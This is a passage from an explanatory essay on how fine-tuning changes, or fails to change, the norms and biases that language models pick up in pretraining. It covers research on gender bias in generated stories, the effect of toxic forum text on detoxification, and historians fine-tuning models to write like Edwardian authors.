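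Training on preferences had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, although one method raised support for action on climate change by 0.27. They attribute the generally small effect to the standard datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually differ in style and length but take much the same position, so a model can learn little about values from them. When the team trained models on 9,453 pairs built to take opposite positions, direct preference optimisation changed Llama 3 3B's support for immigration by 0.53, while another method, which penalises departures from the starting model more heavily, did not change it.

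Talkie's preference training would have had the same limitation whenever both answers to a question about marriage assumed that the wife would stay at home.

The study didn't examine pretraining, and its models had already been trained on plenty of modern opinion. Fine-tuning might take longer to change the answers of a model trained on little text expressing the modern view. The speed of the change is still encouraging for a mixed open model, because it suggests that ordinary fine-tuning data can set a model's stated position on a subject without examples written specifically to teach it.

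### The carpenter and the secretary

A model can give unbiased answers about women's careers and still make every carpenter in its stories a man. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, looked for such assumptions in OLMo 3 7B. They tested the base model and the versions produced by supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, the last of which rewards the model for answers a program can check. Each version wrote stories about people in 15 occupations. Half of the 19,200 stories came from prompts that stated the person's gender, and half from prompts that let the model choose it.

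When the prompt didn't state a gender, each training stage made female characters more common. Compared with the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. The base model was given the opening of a story to continue, while the later versions were given an instruction. This difference could explain part of the first increase, but not the later ones.

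Fine-tuning made the model write about women more often in nearly every occupation, but it hardly changed which occupations had the most and fewest women. Across all versions, the odds that it wrote about a woman were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, but only 0.006 times as high for a carpenter. The typical carpenter was still a man, as in the base model. Overall, the model wrote about women more often than American employment figures would predict, except in the most male-dominated jobs.

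The effect of multiplying the odds depends on the starting point. Suppose that a base model trained on recent text makes a doctor a woman 50% of the time, and one trained on old text does so 2% of the time. (These percentages are invented.) If fine-tuning multiplies the odds by 3.14 in both, the figures become 76% and 6%, so the model trained on old text would still rarely make a doctor a woman. Real fine-tuning might not multiply both by the same amount, and the regression behind these odds ratios assumed that each stage had the same effect on every occupation.

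When the prompt did state a gender, fine-tuning appeared to favour men if judged by how varied the stories were, and women if judged by how positive they were. In the base model, stories about women varied slightly more in content than stories about men. Supervised fine-tuning increased the variety of both, but much more for men, and the two later versions showed no significant gain over the base model for women. Stories about men therefore ended up more varied. Stories about both became less positive, but the fall was smaller for women.

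The team couldn't trace the extra female characters to the fine-tuning data. Words for women were only 7.7% more common there than words for men, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were about men. A developer who counted such words would not have predicted the result. It is therefore hard to predict what the same data would do to a model with different pretraining, such as one that learned about work from the novels of 1900.

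### Whether offensive text makes correction easier

If pretraining leaves traces, the obvious remedy is to remove offensive text beforehand. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found a reason to keep some of it. They pretrained versions of OLMo-1B on a fixed amount of clean web text plus a varying amount from 4chan, an online forum notorious for abuse, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minorities and disabled people:

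| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained without it. After every treatment it was less toxic, by a wide margin after preference training and steering. Steering adjusts the model's internal activations while it writes, here away from a direction associated with toxicity. Strong steering also made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising its average loss from 2.62 to 3.23. Toxicity after steering was lowest when about 10% of the training text came from 4chan and rose again beyond that.

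Li and colleagues explain the result by how a model stores concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has separate internal dimensions, so their directions overlap. For a concept with direction v, they define its entanglement as

E = max |v · w|

where w ranges over the directions of all the other concepts and every direction has length 1. If E is close to 1, any attempt to suppress the concept also suppresses something else. In a tiny artificial model, a rare feature became less entangled as the amount of data containing it grew. In the larger models, a simple classifier could recognise toxic text from the internal activations slightly but reliably better when the training data included 4chan.

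Old prejudice that resembles 4chan, such as a newspaper column full of slurs, may well work the same way. Dated norms probably don't form such a distinct concept. Bradley's opinion shares its vocabulary with thousands of harmless remarks about families, and more text of that kind might not help a model learn what is wrong with it. There are also ready-made tests and correction data for toxicity, but not for polite assumptions about wives. No experiment has yet shown that training on old books makes a model's dated norms easier to correct.

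The benefit also depends on somebody applying the correction. A developer who releases only a base model, as Comma's developer did, would pass on the extra toxicity and leave others to correct it, so the case for filtering out abusive text is stronger there. A modest amount of such text may do more good than harm in a finished assistant, provided that the developer tests the result.

Labelling toxic text is a possible compromise, and Li and colleagues tested two earlier labelling methods on clean data. The first added a toxicity score to each training text, and the second added a sentence saying whether the text was toxic. Every prompt to the finished model then included the label for non-toxic text. Toxicity on ToxiGen fell from 41.4 to 22.0 with the first method and 19.0 with the second, but on another set of prompts it fell only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1. This is the nearest thing to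 a test of the content warnings in Common Corpus. It suggests that labels can help if the developer also uses them when the model answers, but that the benefit may not extend to all kinds of prompts.

Developers can also add good examples to the training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, many of the documents about well-behaved AI described the bad option before rejecting it. The equivalent for dated norms would be more text like Mill's argument for equality or Brennan's rejection of Bradley.

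### Modern models that write as the past

Historians face the opposite problem, because they want to remove present-day ideas from a modern model. For their 2025 experiments, Underwood and colleagues chose 250 passages from books of 1905 to 1914 on subjects that people now understand differently. One was an encyclopedia entry on beriberi, which doctors then often blamed on a fungus and now attribute to a vitamin deficiency. Others described distant countries and drifted into generalisations about race. The team wrote a question for each passage and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about 200 of the pairs at a time, at a total cost of $29.50.

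Three experts then judged whether answers were plausible for a writer in 1914. They accepted 48% of answers from the ordinary GPT-4o-mini, 64% from the larger GPT-4o and 80% from the fine-tuned model. They agreed with one another only 79% of the time. Other experts could still pick out the authentic passage more than half the time, so the answers still had something modern about them despite their convincing style.

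A Victorian model would not necessarily be just as hard to modernise, although both cases involve a small amount of fine-tuning and a large amount of contrary pretraining. The historians set a much higher standard, because they wanted answers that a specialist couldn't tell from the real thing, whereas a chatbot's advice on marriage only has to be acceptable to the person asking. They also used only a few hundred examples, while the fine-tuning in *Alignment Pretraining* used more than two million conversations.

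The effect of fine-tuning also depends on what the pretraining data contained. GPT-4o-mini's data probably included Edwardian prose, and a mixed open corpus likewise includes modern opinions on marriage, if only in Wikipedia and court judgments. A purely historical corpus doesn't include those opinions, so fine-tuning has to supply them, and the results for GPT-4o-mini may underestimate how hard that is.

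Experts struggle to notice a modern attitude in an imitation of 1914 because it looks normal to them, but chatbot users will notice a 1914 attitude at once. This difference works against chatbot developers, because a trace of the wrong era that would pass in the historians' experiment could be all anyone remembers about an assistant's answer.

Newer models have reduced the historians' problem without any special training. On *Chronologic*, GPT-4o scored 26.0 and GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 for writing passages to fit a given setting, on a scale where authentic passages average 90. So a small amount of fine-tuning isn't the only way to move a model between eras, and general improvements in reasoning may help more.

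In the same work, Underwood and colleagues showed reasoning models their own weak answers next to authentic ones, and the models rejected their own 71% to 84% of the time. A model might therefore catch a dated assumption if it reread its draft before replying. But it would have to recognise the assumption as dated, and the models in that experiment had the authentic answer for comparison. Comma and the Pleias models are also far less capable than the models in that experiment.

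### Direct answers and indirect expression

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Bhatia and colleagues asked models for their opinions, Itzhak and colleagues inferred biases by comparing answers to paired prompts, and Gadhia and colleagues inferred assumptions from stories.

A model can express a norm directly, in its answer to a question about that norm, or indirectly, in text about something else. A direct expression would be the answer that married women should be free to work. An indirect one would be a story about newlyweds in which the bride resigns from her job, or a letter inviting a surgeon to dinner, to which the model might add "and your wife".

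Fine-tuning updates the norms in a model's direct answers because its examples include many direct questions with modern replies. Developers also test their models with such questions, so they notice wrong answers. But hardly anyone writes a training example to teach a model that a bride in a story would keep her job. If a judge compares two stories in which she resigns, it will reward the one with better prose, so the comparison won't discourage the older norm.

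What a model learned in pretraining can survive fine-tuning even when the model is questioned directly. The scenarios in *Alignment Pretraining* asked for a direct choice, and large differences remained after fine-tuning, probably because the fine-tuning examples dealt with other subjects. A dated answer to an obscure question, such as whether a widow may remarry within a year, could survive in the same way. Fine-tuning can also change how norms are expressed indirectly, as the extra female characters in OLMo's stories show, but not necessarily in a way that anyone intended or that a count of words in the data would predict.

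Anyone testing a model trained on old text needs to check both its direct answers and the stories it writes. A tester could ask the model whether a wife should work after marriage, then have it write a few hundred stories about newlyweds and count how many wives give up their jobs. The model might reject the norm that wives should stop working every time it is asked, and still follow that norm in a third of the stories.

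Prompts in old-fashioned English are a separate risk, even when they ask a direct question. Almost all fine-tuning examples are in modern English, so they may change how a model answers "Should my wife quit her job?" but have much less effect on how it answers "Ought a wife to relinquish her situation?" The old wording is also a strong cue for the model to draw on the period text in its training corpus.

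GPT-4o kept its modern style even when replying to Edwardian prompts, which is somewhat reassuring. But newer models match the period of a prompt far more closely. That makes them better at historical fiction. It may also make them more likely to answer an old-fashioned question with an old-fashioned opinion, even when the person asking just writes in an old-fashioned style.
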